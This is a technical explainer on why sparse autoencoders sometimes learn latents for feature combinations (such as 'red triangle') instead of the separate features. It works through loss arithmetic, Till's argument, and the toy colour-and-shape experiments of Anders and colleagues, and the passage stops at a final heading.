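# How Sparse Autoencoders Learn Feature Combinations in Toy Models

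## What does it mean to learn a combination instead of its parts?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to take apart the internal activity of a larger one. At each layer, a language model turns a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and the individual numbers rarely mean anything a person could name. The SAE rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions from a long dictionary learned in training. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry stands for one thing, such as French text or the colour red. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into 4,096 directions and argued that the typical direction has a readable meaning. Sometimes, though, the dictionary has an entry for a combination, such as "red triangle", but none for "red" or "triangle".

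Recent papers use *feature* for a property that the network represents and *latent* for a direction that the SAE has learned, which may or may not match a feature. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) makes this distinction in a footnote, while Bricken and colleagues used "feature" for both. When an experimenter makes the data and chooses its features, those are the true features. A latent that stands for two or more true features at once is a conjunction latent, which some papers call a "composed feature" or "combo latent".

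### Eight latents or fifteen

The stock example has five colours (white, red, green, blue, black) and three shapes (circle, triangle, square), and every input pairs one colour with one shape. It comes from Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on the ways a group of neurons could represent coloured shapes. Olah borrowed it from Thorpe, who devised it in 1989 to compare neural codes. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) then modelled their synthetic data on it in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, though the model they trained was smaller, with two features in each set.

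Suppose each input has one of five colours and one of three shapes. A factored dictionary has a latent for each colour and each shape, so it needs 5 + 3 = 8 latents, two of which are active on any input. A dictionary of conjunctions has a latent for each colour-shape pair, so it needs 5 × 3 = 15 latents, only one of which is active at a time. Both describe every input exactly. With fifty colours and thirty shapes, the factored dictionary needs 80 latents and the conjunction dictionary needs 1,500. But training rewards an SAE for keeping few latents active, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "red triangle" to illustrate how that reward can favour a latent for the pair.

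The dictionary of fifteen latents has no latent for red. It has three latents for red things, one per shape, and they show what they have in common only through their geometry. If the true features are perpendicular and equally strong, the decoder directions for "red circle" and "red triangle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Olah notes that a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, could still predict redness from such a code by adding up the three latents, but he thinks it would be wrong to say the code has a "red" feature. For interpretability he prefers the factored code, because a reader can understand it part by part.

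Representing a pair of features as a unit can be useful to a network. Suppose a later neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles but stay silent for black triangles and white circles. This is easy with one neuron per pair. With separate colour and shape neurons, no weighted sum can do it, because the two wanted inputs contain the same four parts as the two unwanted ones, so the wanted scores and the unwanted scores add up to the same total. But if the network stores red and triangle separately and the SAE learns the pair as one feature, anyone reading the dictionary gets a wrong account of the network.

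### The autoencoder and its loss

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard SAE in two lines:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here *x* is the activation vector. The encoder subtracts a learned offset, b_pre, from *x*, then takes the dot product of the result with each latent's row of W_enc and adds that latent's bias. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, giving the latent activations *z*, most of which are zero in a well-trained SAE. The decoder multiplies each activation by its latent's column of W_dec, sums the results, and adds b_pre back to give the reconstruction x̂. There are usually many more latents than numbers in *x*.

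The bias and the ReLU make a conjunction latent possible. If both features of a red triangle have strength 1 and b_pre is zero, then *x* = *r* + *t*, where *r* and *t* are the directions for red and triangle, perpendicular and of length 1. A latent for red needs only the encoder direction *r*, which gives a score of 1 whenever red is present. A latent for "red triangle" can use the encoder direction *r* + *t* with a bias of −1. A red triangle scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the latent fires. A red circle scores 1 − 1 = 0 and a blue circle scores −1, so the ReLU keeps the latent off for both. This is a logical AND, but it depends on the strengths being equal, because a red circle whose red had strength 2 would also make the latent fire.

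Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The L1 penalty is the sum of the latents' activations, and the experimenter sets its weight, λ. If decoder columns could be any length, an SAE could halve every activation and double every decoder column to get the same reconstruction with half the penalty. To prevent this, Anders and colleagues rescaled each decoder column to length 1 at every training step. Unit-length columns are the usual convention.

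Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on an input, low. It is 2 for the factored colour-and-shape dictionary and 1 for the dictionary of pairs. Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly because a count does not change smoothly, so training uses an L1 penalty instead. Gao and colleagues call this an imperfect substitute, since it also shrinks activations that ought to be large. They use TopK, an idea from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. This removes the L1 term and lets the experimenter choose L0 directly. On the colour-and-shape data, *k* = 2 allows one latent for the colour and one for the shape. With *k* = 1, the factored dictionary cannot fully reconstruct any input, since a single latent would have to represent both.

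Neither term of the loss measures whether the latents are the right ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote with an extreme case. An infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, but its dictionary would have no interesting structure. Similarly, in the colour-and-shape data, a dictionary of the fifteen pairs has the same error as a dictionary of the eight parts and a lower L0.

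### Why the experiments use made-up activations

If the two dictionaries can't be distinguished by their loss, an experimenter could compare the latents with the network's real features, but nobody has a list of those features for a language model. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. Researchers have since relied on indirect scores, such as how well a written description predicts when a latent fires. These scores can mislead. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with some weights frozen at random values or held close to them scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

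The same difficulty makes remedies hard to evaluate. Anders and colleagues point out that a change to SAE training may produce different latents on a language model without anyone being able to tell whether they are the true features or another set of slightly wrong ones. In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and can therefore measure how well an SAE recovers them. The experimenter also controls how often each feature occurs and which ones occur together, and *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) gives control over co-occurrence as its reason for using toy data.

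There are two common ways to make the activations. The simpler one needs no network. The experimenter assigns each feature a direction, randomly chooses which features are active, and adds up the directions of the active ones. One set-up in *Broken Latents*, a post from December 2024, has four features with perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is active with probability 0.2 and always has strength 1 when active.

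The other way is to train a very small network and use its hidden layer, as Anders and colleagues did. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. A two-dimensional layer has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can fit five features into it by letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because activity along one direction also registers weakly on its neighbours. This interference matters little when features are rarely active together.

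Elhage and colleagues start from a vector *x* with one entry per feature. Each entry is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the vector to a shorter one and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* trained a network on squared error, weighted by each feature's assigned importance. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the features it represented and their arrangement depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in exactly opposite directions). At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

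After training, column *i* of *W* is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. An experimenter can train an SAE on the hidden vectors *h* alone, then compare its latents with the columns of *W*. Strictly, though, a result holds only for the generator that produced the data. Shi and colleagues add that applying it to a trained network requires checking how that network's features are distributed, which is also unknown.

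### How to read a table of cosine similarities

The comparison is a table with a row for each latent and a column for each true feature. Each cell holds the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and the feature's direction, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Here is an idealised example with four perpendicular features.

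| Latent | red | blue | triangle | circle | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | red |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | triangle |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | red and triangle in equal parts |
| 4 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.45 | blue, with half as much circle |

A row with two entries of 0.71 and zeros elsewhere describes a latent that combines two features equally. The sum *r* + *t* has length √2, so the unit-length latent is (*r* + *t*)/√2, and its dot product with each feature is 1/√2, or about 0.71. An equal mixture of three features has a dot product of about 0.58 with each. When the true features are perpendicular, the squares of the entries in a row add up to at most 1. A row with a single 0.71 and zeros elsewhere therefore describes a latent with half of its squared length in a direction perpendicular to every true feature, which is a different fault from combining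 features.

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) rearranges them to match each latent's number to its feature's. A fully correct dictionary then appears as a diagonal of ones. In the paper's plots, fainter entries off the diagonal show latents that include a small share of another feature. The share is positive when that feature and the latent's own tend to occur together, and negative when they tend not to.

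Superposition changes these scores. If two features have a cosine similarity of *c*, an equal mixture scores √((1 + *c*)/2) with each of them. In the superposition experiments of *Broken Latents*, *c* is ±0.05, so the score is between 0.69 and 0.72, close to the 0.71 for orthogonal features. Antipodal pairs have a larger effect. Suppose four features form two perpendicular antipodal pairs in two dimensions. A latent halfway between one feature and its perpendicular neighbour scores 0.71 with both of them and −0.71 with their opposites, so its row has four large entries although it combines only two features.

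A latent's decoder row can also look right when the latent behaves wrongly, because the decoder determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder determines when it fires. *Broken Latents* describes an SAE with four latents and four true features, where feature 0 was active whenever feature 1 was. One latent's decoder matched feature 0 exactly, but its encoder kept it from firing whenever feature 1 was present. On those inputs, another latent supplied the sum of both features.

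Larger experiments have too many cells to inspect, so researchers reduce the table to one number, and the choice of number affects how conjunctions count. Shi and colleagues describe two methods in use. The first counts a true feature as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, so the fifteen-pair dictionary recovers none of the eight colours and shapes. The second, Hungarian matching, pairs latents with features one to one to maximise total similarity, and reports the mean. The fifteen-pair dictionary scores 0.71 by this method, but so would a dictionary that found 71% of the features perfectly and had zero similarity to the rest.

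Bolik and colleagues test which latents fire instead of comparing directions. They present two true features separately, record the active latents each time, and then present the features together. A factored dictionary should activate the union of the two sets, whereas a conjunction latent would fire only for the pair. In their synthetic data, with 70 true features, sufficiently wide SAEs came close to the union. They also tested language-model activations, where "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow", but the sets did not combine so simply. Because the true features are unknown in this case, the test cannot show whether conjunction latents were responsible or whether the model itself represents a yellow shovel differently.

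## Why would the training objective favour combinations?

In the LessWrong post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) argued that even an SAE with few latents could learn a combination, and drop a true feature entirely to make room for it. One might expect such an SAE to learn the parts instead, since in the colour-and-shape example a dictionary of pairs needs more latents than a dictionary of parts. Till was trying to explain why the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues had one latent for "the" in mathematical prose and another for "the" in physics writing. He suspected that each was the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for the subject matter.

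Till's case has three true features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common, and when they occur together they do so in roughly fixed proportions. Feature 3 is rare. A researcher would want one latent for each feature. Till describes a dictionary that instead has one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and one for the two together, with none for feature 3. Someone reading this dictionary would not learn that feature 3 exists. They would probably also not notice that the third latent is a combination, because the inputs that activate it have a sensible description.

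This dictionary is sparser, since an input with features 1 and 2 activates one latent instead of two. It also reconstructs worse, since it leaves out feature 3 whenever that feature occurs. Till argued that the gain in sparsity outweighs the worse reconstruction if feature 3 is rare enough and λ is high enough. Till's post gives no formula for this argument, so the calculations below are not from the post. They use only the standard loss.

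### What the penalty saves

Suppose the two common features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both have strength 1. With a separate latent for each feature, both activations are 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. The sum of the two features has length √2, so a single latent pointing in that direction needs an activation of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Merging the pair halves the number of active latents but cuts the L1 penalty by only 29%, so the L1 penalty favours merging less than a penalty on the number of active latents would.

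This ignores the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, which *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024) treats as a main cause of poor reconstruction. Take one feature of strength 1 and one latent with activation *a*. The loss is

$$(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

and its minimum is at *a* = 1 − λ/2, not at 1. With λ = 1 the latent reconstructs half of the feature, which is the example that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use to illustrate the effect. Putting the best *a* back into the loss gives λ − λ²/4 for each feature. For a merged pair, the quantity to minimise is (√2 − *a*)² + λ*a*, and the minimum is √2λ − λ²/4. The saving each time the two features occur together is therefore

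$$2\left(\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) - \left(\sqrt{2}\,\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = (2-\sqrt{2})\,\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4} \approx 0.586\lambda - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

Shrinkage makes the saving slightly smaller. Each active latent can lower the loss by λ²/4 by reconstructing slightly too weakly, so two separate latents lower it by twice as much as one combined latent. At λ = 0.1, the saving is 0.056, out of a loss of 0.195 for the two separate latents.

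The reduction in loss comes entirely from the L1 penalty, since both dictionaries could reconstruct the pair perfectly if λ were zero. But even without the L1 penalty, squared error favours mixing correlated features when too few latents are allowed to fire, according to *Sparse but Wrong*.

### When the rare feature loses its latent

In Till's dictionary, feature 3 has no latent, so each occurrence adds its full squared length, 1, to the loss. With a latent of its own it would have added λ − λ²/4. The extra cost is 1 − λ + λ²/4, which equals (1 − λ/2)². Inputs with only feature 1 or only feature 2 cost the same under both dictionaries. Till's dictionary therefore has the lower average loss when

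$$\frac{P(\text{1 and 2 together})}{P(\text{3})} > \frac{(1-\lambda/2)^2}{0.586\lambda - \lambda^2/4}$$

where *P* is the share of inputs on which the event happens. The condition is simplest if feature 3 always fires alone, but its company makes no difference as long as its direction is perpendicular to the others, because its contribution to the loss is then separate from theirs.

| λ | Saving per joint occurrence | Cost per missed rare feature | How many times as common the pair must be |
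|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.990 | 170 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.903 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.563 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.336 | 0.250 | 0.74 |

At λ = 0.1, then, the objective favours a combination latent only if features 1 and 2 occur together about sixteen times as often as feature 3 occurs at all. This condition is hard to meet with three features, but easier in a language model, where common words and common subjects often occur together and some features are extremely rare. At λ = 1, the objective can favour the combination even when the pair is less common than feature 3, because shrinkage is already so severe that a latent for feature 3 reduces the loss very little.

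These values of λ apply to features of strength 1. At strength 2, λ = 0.2 has the same effect as λ = 0.1 at strength 1. Published values may also need converting. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the activation vector but sum the L1 penalty, so for their 512-neuron layer, the equivalent λ in the formula above is 512 times the published one.

A third dictionary can beat the two compared so far. The SAE has three latents for four kinds of input: feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone, both, and feature 3. It could have latents for feature 1 alone, the pair and feature 3, but none for feature 2 alone. The pair's latent can fire weakly on feature 2 and cover part of it, so at λ = 0.1 each occurrence of feature 2 alone adds 0.47 to the loss, compared with 0.90 for each occurrence of feature 3 when that has no latent. Till's outcome therefore also requires features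 1 and 2 each to occur alone about twice as often as feature 3, or more. If one of them rarely occurs alone, the dictionary keeps a latent for feature 3 and still contains a conjunction latent.

Whether the training objective favours a combination depends partly on how correlated the features are. If three independent features each appear on 1% of inputs, any two of them appear together on only 0.01%, a hundred times less often than the third feature appears. For independent features of equal frequency, the pair is never common enough to displace the third feature unless λ is above about 0.87. This is consistent with *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (2025), which gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an SAE to recover the true features. The conditions include extreme sparsity of those features, sparse activation and enough latents.

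One reply to Till's argument, which the post considers, is to lower λ. The table supports this for the rare feature, which is much harder to displace at λ = 0.01 than at 0.5. But Till doubted that any value would both keep the dictionary sparse and stop it from learning combinations, and noted that Bricken and colleagues had found families of similar latents at every value they tried.

The other reply is to add latents. With a fourth latent, the SAE can represent both feature 3 and the pair, so it doesn't have to drop the rare feature if the proportions of features 1 and 2 stay fixed. But the conjunction latent remains, and because it no longer displaces anything, it lowers the training loss at every λ between 0 and 2, the range in which a latent for a single feature is worth having. The reduction is largest at a λ of about 1.17 and shrinks as λ falls from there, but it stays positive.

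### An encoder that keeps the parts silent

This argument assumes that the latents for features 1 and 2 stay off when the pair's latent fires. As Till noted, there would be no saving if all three fired together. The AND latent described earlier, with its bias of −1, stays off when one feature is missing, but it doesn't turn off the latents for the individual features when both are present.

A reader of Till's post asked which encoder biases would make the scheme work, and another reader supplied them. Each input is a pair of numbers giving the strengths of the two features, B first and then A, so A alone is (0, 1), B alone is (1, 0) and both together are (1, 1). The encoder has three rows, and the table gives each latent's score before the ReLU.

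| Input | Row (−1, 1), bias 0 | Row (1, 1), bias −1 | Row (1, −1), bias 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The ReLU turns the negative scores into zeros, leaving exactly one latent active on each kind of input. The matching decoder directions are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), which reproduce the inputs without error. Dividing the middle direction by √2 gives it length 1, and multiplying its encoder row and bias by √2 makes the activation √2, as in the earlier calculation. The latent for "A alone" uses a negative weight to subtract the strength of B from the strength of A, so it is off when B is present.

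An SAE with tied weights, in which each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same, cannot do this. The decoder direction for "A alone" has to be (0, 1), or the reconstruction of A would include some of B. The encoder direction is then also (0, 1), so the latent's score is the same whether or not B is present. No bias can separate two inputs with the same score, so the latent also fires on the pair and the saving disappears. Weight tying therefore looks like a remedy, although *Broken Latents* reports that tied SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B still seemed to have a similar problem. Till proposed penalising decoder directions that are not perpendicular to one another.

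There is some evidence that trained SAEs give the same latent different encoder and decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues left the weights untied after finding that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that were further apart, which helped to distinguish the features. Their three latents for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) behaved like this. Their paper also quotes a replication by Neel Nanda, which found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and its decoder. In the three-latent construction, the similarity is 0.71 for the two single-feature latents and 1 for the pair latent. A low similarity does not by itself show that an SAE has learned combinations, because an encoder can tilt for other reasons, such as reducing interference between overlapping features.

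Gradient descent may also fail to find a dictionary with lower loss, even when one exists. Taggart reported the earliest test in a comment under Till's post. In a toy SAE trained on perpendicular true features, no latent matched an individual feature. Taggart called this a minimal proof of concept and said it could not show that the same would happen in a larger model. The result supports the claim that SAEs can learn combinations instead of individual features, but Taggart did not explain how the data had combined the features, so readers cannot check the conditions. Till replied that the results were hard to follow and asked for a fuller account. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, published three weeks after Till's post, reported an experiment prompted by the same argument.

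### What varying strengths cost

Till assumed at first that features 1 and 2 occur in fixed proportions. A conjunction latent has one decoder direction, so it always adds its features in the same ratio. If their strengths are *a* and *b*, a latent along the diagonal does best by giving each feature the average, (*a* + *b*)/2, which leaves a squared error of (*a* − *b*)²/2. The net saving from using the pair's latent alone becomes

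$$0.293\lambda\,(a+b) - \frac{\lambda^2}{4} - \frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

With strengths of 1.2 and 0.8, the error term is 0.08. At λ = 0.1 this exceeds the saving of 0.056, so using one latent for the pair raises the objective by 0.024. At λ = 0.5 the saving only falls from 0.230 to 0.150. If the two strengths vary independently around 1 with standard deviation σ, the average error is σ², and the average saving disappears when σ exceeds about 0.24 at λ = 0.1, or 0.48 at λ = 0.5. Modest variation therefore removes the advantage of using one latent for the pair when the penalty is low.

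These figures still overstate how well the lone latent does, because they assume it produces the ideal activation on every input. The bias that keeps it off for a single feature also makes its activation inaccurate when both are present. If both strengths are 1.2, the encoder row (1, 1) with bias −1 gives an activation of 1.4, so the latent adds 1.4 of each feature instead of 1.2.

Other latents can make up some of the difference, however. With strengths of 1.2 for B and 0.8 for A, the pair's latent could add 0.8 of each and the latent for B could add the missing 0.4. The activations sum to 0.8 × √2 + 0.4 = 1.53, which is below the 2 that separate latents need, so L1 favours this solution even though both solutions use two active latents. The encoder row for "B alone" already gives the right 0.4, since it subtracts one strength from the other. The pair's latent would need to output the smaller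 of the two strengths, which a single ReLU unit cannot do for every input, so a trained SAE can only approximate this solution. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports this kind of behaviour in toy models whose co-occurring features vary in relative strength. A latent that would have switched off completely at fixed strengths sometimes fired weakly instead.

Till expected an SAE with spare capacity to respond to varying proportions by learning a separate combination for each of several ratios. Suppose that half of the joint occurrences have strengths of 1.2 and 0.8 and the other half have 0.8 and 1.2. A latent for each ratio reconstructs both kinds exactly, with an activation of √(1.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.44, compared with a total of 2 for separate latents. At λ = 0.1 this lowers the loss by 0.053 per joint occurrence, nearly as much as when the strengths are equal. An SAE with four latents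 could use two for the ratios and two for the individual features in the pair, leaving none for feature 3. This dictionary has a lower loss than the factored one once the pair is about 17 times as common as feature 3, so adding a fourth latent may not be enough for the SAE to learn feature 3.

### With no limit on the number of latents

Continuing in this way leads to the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues describe, which can give every kind of input its own latent. This SAE also minimises the L1 penalty. The reconstruction is a sum of arrows, one for each active latent, and each arrow's length equals that latent's activation. The sum of several arrows can never be longer than their lengths added together. To reconstruct *x* exactly, the activations must therefore add up to at least the length of *x*, and they add up to exactly that only when every active latent points along *x*.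 For *m* perpendicular features of strength 1, the penalty is *m*λ with separate latents and λ√*m* with a single latent. The gap widens with *m*, and for three features the penalties are 3λ and 1.73λ.

The three-latent encoder extends to this case too. To detect one particular combination of *m* features, a latent needs a weight of +1 on each of them, −1 on every other feature, and a bias of −(*m* − 1). The score is 1 for that exact combination and 0 or less for any other. But three features that can each be on or off have 7 non-empty combinations, and 20 features have 1,048,575. The reader who raised the point found this growth somewhat reassuring, since no practical SAE could have a latent for every combination. The reader also preferred too much splitting to too little, arguing that researchers can still trace a model's workings through split features. Till replied that rare features could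 still be missing entirely, even from the combinations.

Till also questioned whether an SAE with one hidden layer could reach this limit when inputs differ in strength, and a small example supports the doubt. Suppose A and B each have strength 2 when they occur alone and strength 1 when they occur together. The joint input (1, 1) is then halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2). A latent's score before the ReLU changes linearly with the input, so its score on the joint input is the average of its scores on the other two. If that average is positive, at least one of those two scores is positive. Any latent that fires on A and B together must therefore also fire on A alone or on B alone, however many latents the SAE has.

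## What happened in the first colour-and-shape experiment?

Till's argument was about which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training does not always find that dictionary. In March 2024, Evan Anders, Clement Neo, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and Jessica Howard tested the argument on data whose features they had chosen. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* uses two colours and two shapes, which is about the smallest data set that can test it. This let them plot everything in two dimensions. They also published their code so that others could try changes to SAE training on the same problem.

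### Two colours and two shapes

Each data vector has four entries, one for each true feature. The post labels the features x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, but this report calls them red, blue, triangle and circle for clarity. Every vector contains exactly one colour and one shape, and each of the four pairs has a probability of 0.25. Each feature therefore occurs in half of all vectors, and a vector's colour gives no information about its shape.

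The amplitudes are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Anders and colleagues used a coefficient *C* to control how closely the two amplitudes in a vector matched, replacing the shape's amplitude *y* with *Cx* + (1 − *C*)*y*, where *x* is the colour's amplitude. They studied only *C* = 1 and *C* = 0. At *C* = 1 the amplitudes are identical, so a red triangle is always (*A*, 0, *A*, 0) for some *A*. At *C* = 0 they are independent, so a strong red can come with a faint triangle.

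They called the data with identical amplitudes contrived and thought an SAE should perhaps be expected to find pairs in it, because pairs may describe it more naturally than the four features do. Even with independent amplitudes, someone could object that a colour is hardly a separate feature if it never appears without a shape. So they also made a version in which some vectors are one-hot, containing a colour or a shape but not both. They tried making 50% and 75% of the vectors one-hot and published results for 75%, where the probabilities are as follows.

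| | triangle | circle | no shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| blue | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| no colour | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

The four pairs share the remaining 25% equally. Red now occurs in 31% of vectors, and it occurs alone in three out of five of those. The SAE's training data therefore contain each true feature by itself three times as often as any particular pair.

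### How the small network stores them

Anders and colleagues first trained a network with four inputs and two hidden dimensions on these vectors, using the compress-and-restore design of Elhage and colleagues. They trained it on 10,000 batches of 1,000 vectors to minimise squared error, weighting all features equally.

The network stored all four features as two opposed pairs of directions in the plane. In the post's plots, red points right and blue points left, while triangle points up and circle points down. The network could have learned this cross at any angle, so the post rotates its plots to put the colours on the horizontal axis. A hidden vector is the sum of its features' vectors, so when the colour and shape have equal amplitudes, each combination lies exactly on the diagonal between its two features. A red triangle, for example, lies up and to the right.

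This arrangement surprised the experimenters, because networks usually store more features than they have dimensions only when the features are rare, and each of these occurs in half the vectors. It works because the two features sharing an axis never occur together. For example, a red triangle with both amplitudes at 0.8 has a hidden vector of 0.8 east and 0.8 north. When the network multiplies this by its weights again, red and triangle each score 0.8 while blue and circle each score −0.8, and the final ReLU turns the negative scores into zeros. With arrows of length 1 and no bias, the network restores every possible input exactly. If red and blue occurred independently, they would sometimes be active together and cancel out. Anders and colleagues add in a footnote that they measured sparsity only by how often a feature occurs, and that the data are probably sparse by some truer definition.

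### Four latents and twenty-five settings

The SAE received only the two-dimensional hidden vectors *h*. It had four latents, enough for the four features or for the four pairs but not for both. Its loss differed slightly from the standard one:

$$L = \frac{\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert h \rVert_2^2} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the share of the vector's squared length that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It is called the "fraction of variance explained" in the post, although a perfect reconstruction scores 0. This form was chosen so that an SAE that outputs nothing scores 1 whatever the size of the layer. A 10% error also adds as much to the loss for a faint red triangle as for a strong one. The values of λ are still roughly comparable with those in the earlier calculations, because for a vector whose colour and shape both have the average amplitude of 0.5, this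 loss balances error against penalty as the standard loss does for features of strength 1 at the same λ.

Training used the Adam optimiser for 125,000 batches of 1,024 vectors, or 128 million vectors in all. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose from zero over the first tenth of training and fell back to zero over the last fifth.

Anders and colleagues tried every combination of five learning rates (0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003) and five values of λ (0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1). At each of the 25 settings they trained five SAEs from different random starts, 125 in total for each kind of data. From each group of five they plotted the run with the lowest loss and the most monosemantic run, meaning the one whose latents came closest to responding to one true feature each. On a language model, only the lowest-loss run could be identified, because the true features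 are unknown.

### What the SAEs learned

For identical amplitudes, the post shows all five runs at a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.3. Most of the latents pointed between the arms of the cross, such as one in the lowest-loss run that combined blue and triangle. Only one latent across the five runs matched a true feature. In the whole grid, a single setting, with a low λ and a moderate learning rate, gave a mostly monosemantic run. Anders and colleagues thought the low λ might make sense, since a heavier penalty pushes the SAE towards fewer active latents. But the run was not perfectly monosemantic, and they wondered if its λ was too low to enforce sparsity at all.

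The latents did not settle exactly on the diagonals, though. Till commented under the post that perfectly diagonal latents would have been optimal for these data whatever the value of λ, and that very few of the settings came close. Training therefore failed to minimise the loss, as well as failing to produce the result the researchers wanted. Till suspected that an SAE with so few parameters easily gets stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Anders agreed that the learned directions could describe all four kinds of input but did not look optimal for either the reconstruction or the penalty.

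With independent amplitudes, the SAEs learned the pairs more cleanly, and almost every setting gave nearly perfect diagonals. Some runs at high learning rates and low λ found the true features, but in those cases another run at the same setting learned pairs and reached a lower loss. Choosing between the runs by loss would therefore have meant discarding the correct dictionary. Anders and colleagues called it strange that the effect was worse here, where the pairs are less prominent in the data.

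The size of the penalty does not explain the difference. The post gives no figures for the penalty, but they follow from the geometry. Suppose a dictionary of pairs has to reconstruct an input with red at 0.8 and triangle at 0.4. The "red triangle" latent adds both in equal amounts, so the "red circle" latent has to fire as well, even though the input contains no circle. Circle is the opposite direction to triangle in this plane, so adding some "red circle" increases the red and reduces the triangle. The two activations are 0.85 and 0.28, which sum to 1.13, compared with 1.2 for a factored dictionary, which has separate latents for red and triangle. Both dictionaries have two latents active. In general, the dictionary of pairs needs a total activation of √2 times the larger amplitude, and the factored dictionary needs the sum of the two amplitudes.

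The table gives the average total activation for exact reconstruction, assuming the network stores the features as a perfect cross with arms of length 1. Multiplying each value by λ gives the average penalty.

| Data | Factored dictionary | Dictionary of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always a pair, identical amplitudes | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Always a pair, independent amplitudes | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% one-hot, independent amplitudes | 0.63 | 0.77 |

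Making the amplitudes independent cuts the saving from 29% to 6%, but the SAEs found the pairs more reliably. Readers of the post looked for the reason in the data rather than in the saving. The small saving fits the finding that runs with pairs had the lower loss, although at λ = 0.01 the gap is only about 0.0006, on a scale where an SAE that outputs nothing has a loss of 1.

### When most inputs contain a single feature

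The SAEs learned the true features more often when 75% of the vectors were one-hot. The lowest-loss run then learned them at some settings, whereas it had done so at none when every vector contained a pair. Other settings still produced pairs, and the experimenters saw no robust trend with either the learning rate or λ. They took this as a warning, because the SAE could miss the true features even though three-quarters of the vectors contained only one of them and the amplitudes were independent.

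Anders and colleagues attribute the composed features to the L1 penalty in their summary. That fits the data in which every vector is a pair, but the last row of the table suggests a different cause here. A dictionary of pairs can represent red alone only by firing "red triangle" and "red circle" together at 0.71 each, so that the shapes cancel. The total activation is then 1.41, compared with 1 for a single latent for red. With 75% one-hot vectors, the dictionary of pairs therefore needs about 23% more activation than the factored one, and the penalty favours the true features. By the same arithmetic, for independent amplitudes, the penalty favours the true features once more than about 22% of vectors are one-hot, and both of the shares that Anders and colleagues tried are well above that.

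If the network still stored the features as a cross, the SAEs that learned pairs from these data had probably got stuck during training, as Till suspected of the earlier ones. When λ is small, the penalty does little to get them out. At λ = 0.01, the factored dictionary's advantage is only 0.0014. The one-hot result is therefore weak evidence for Till's original claim that the objective itself rewards combinations, though it does show that an SAE can learn combinations when the objective doesn't reward them.

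### Why two sets of two is a special case

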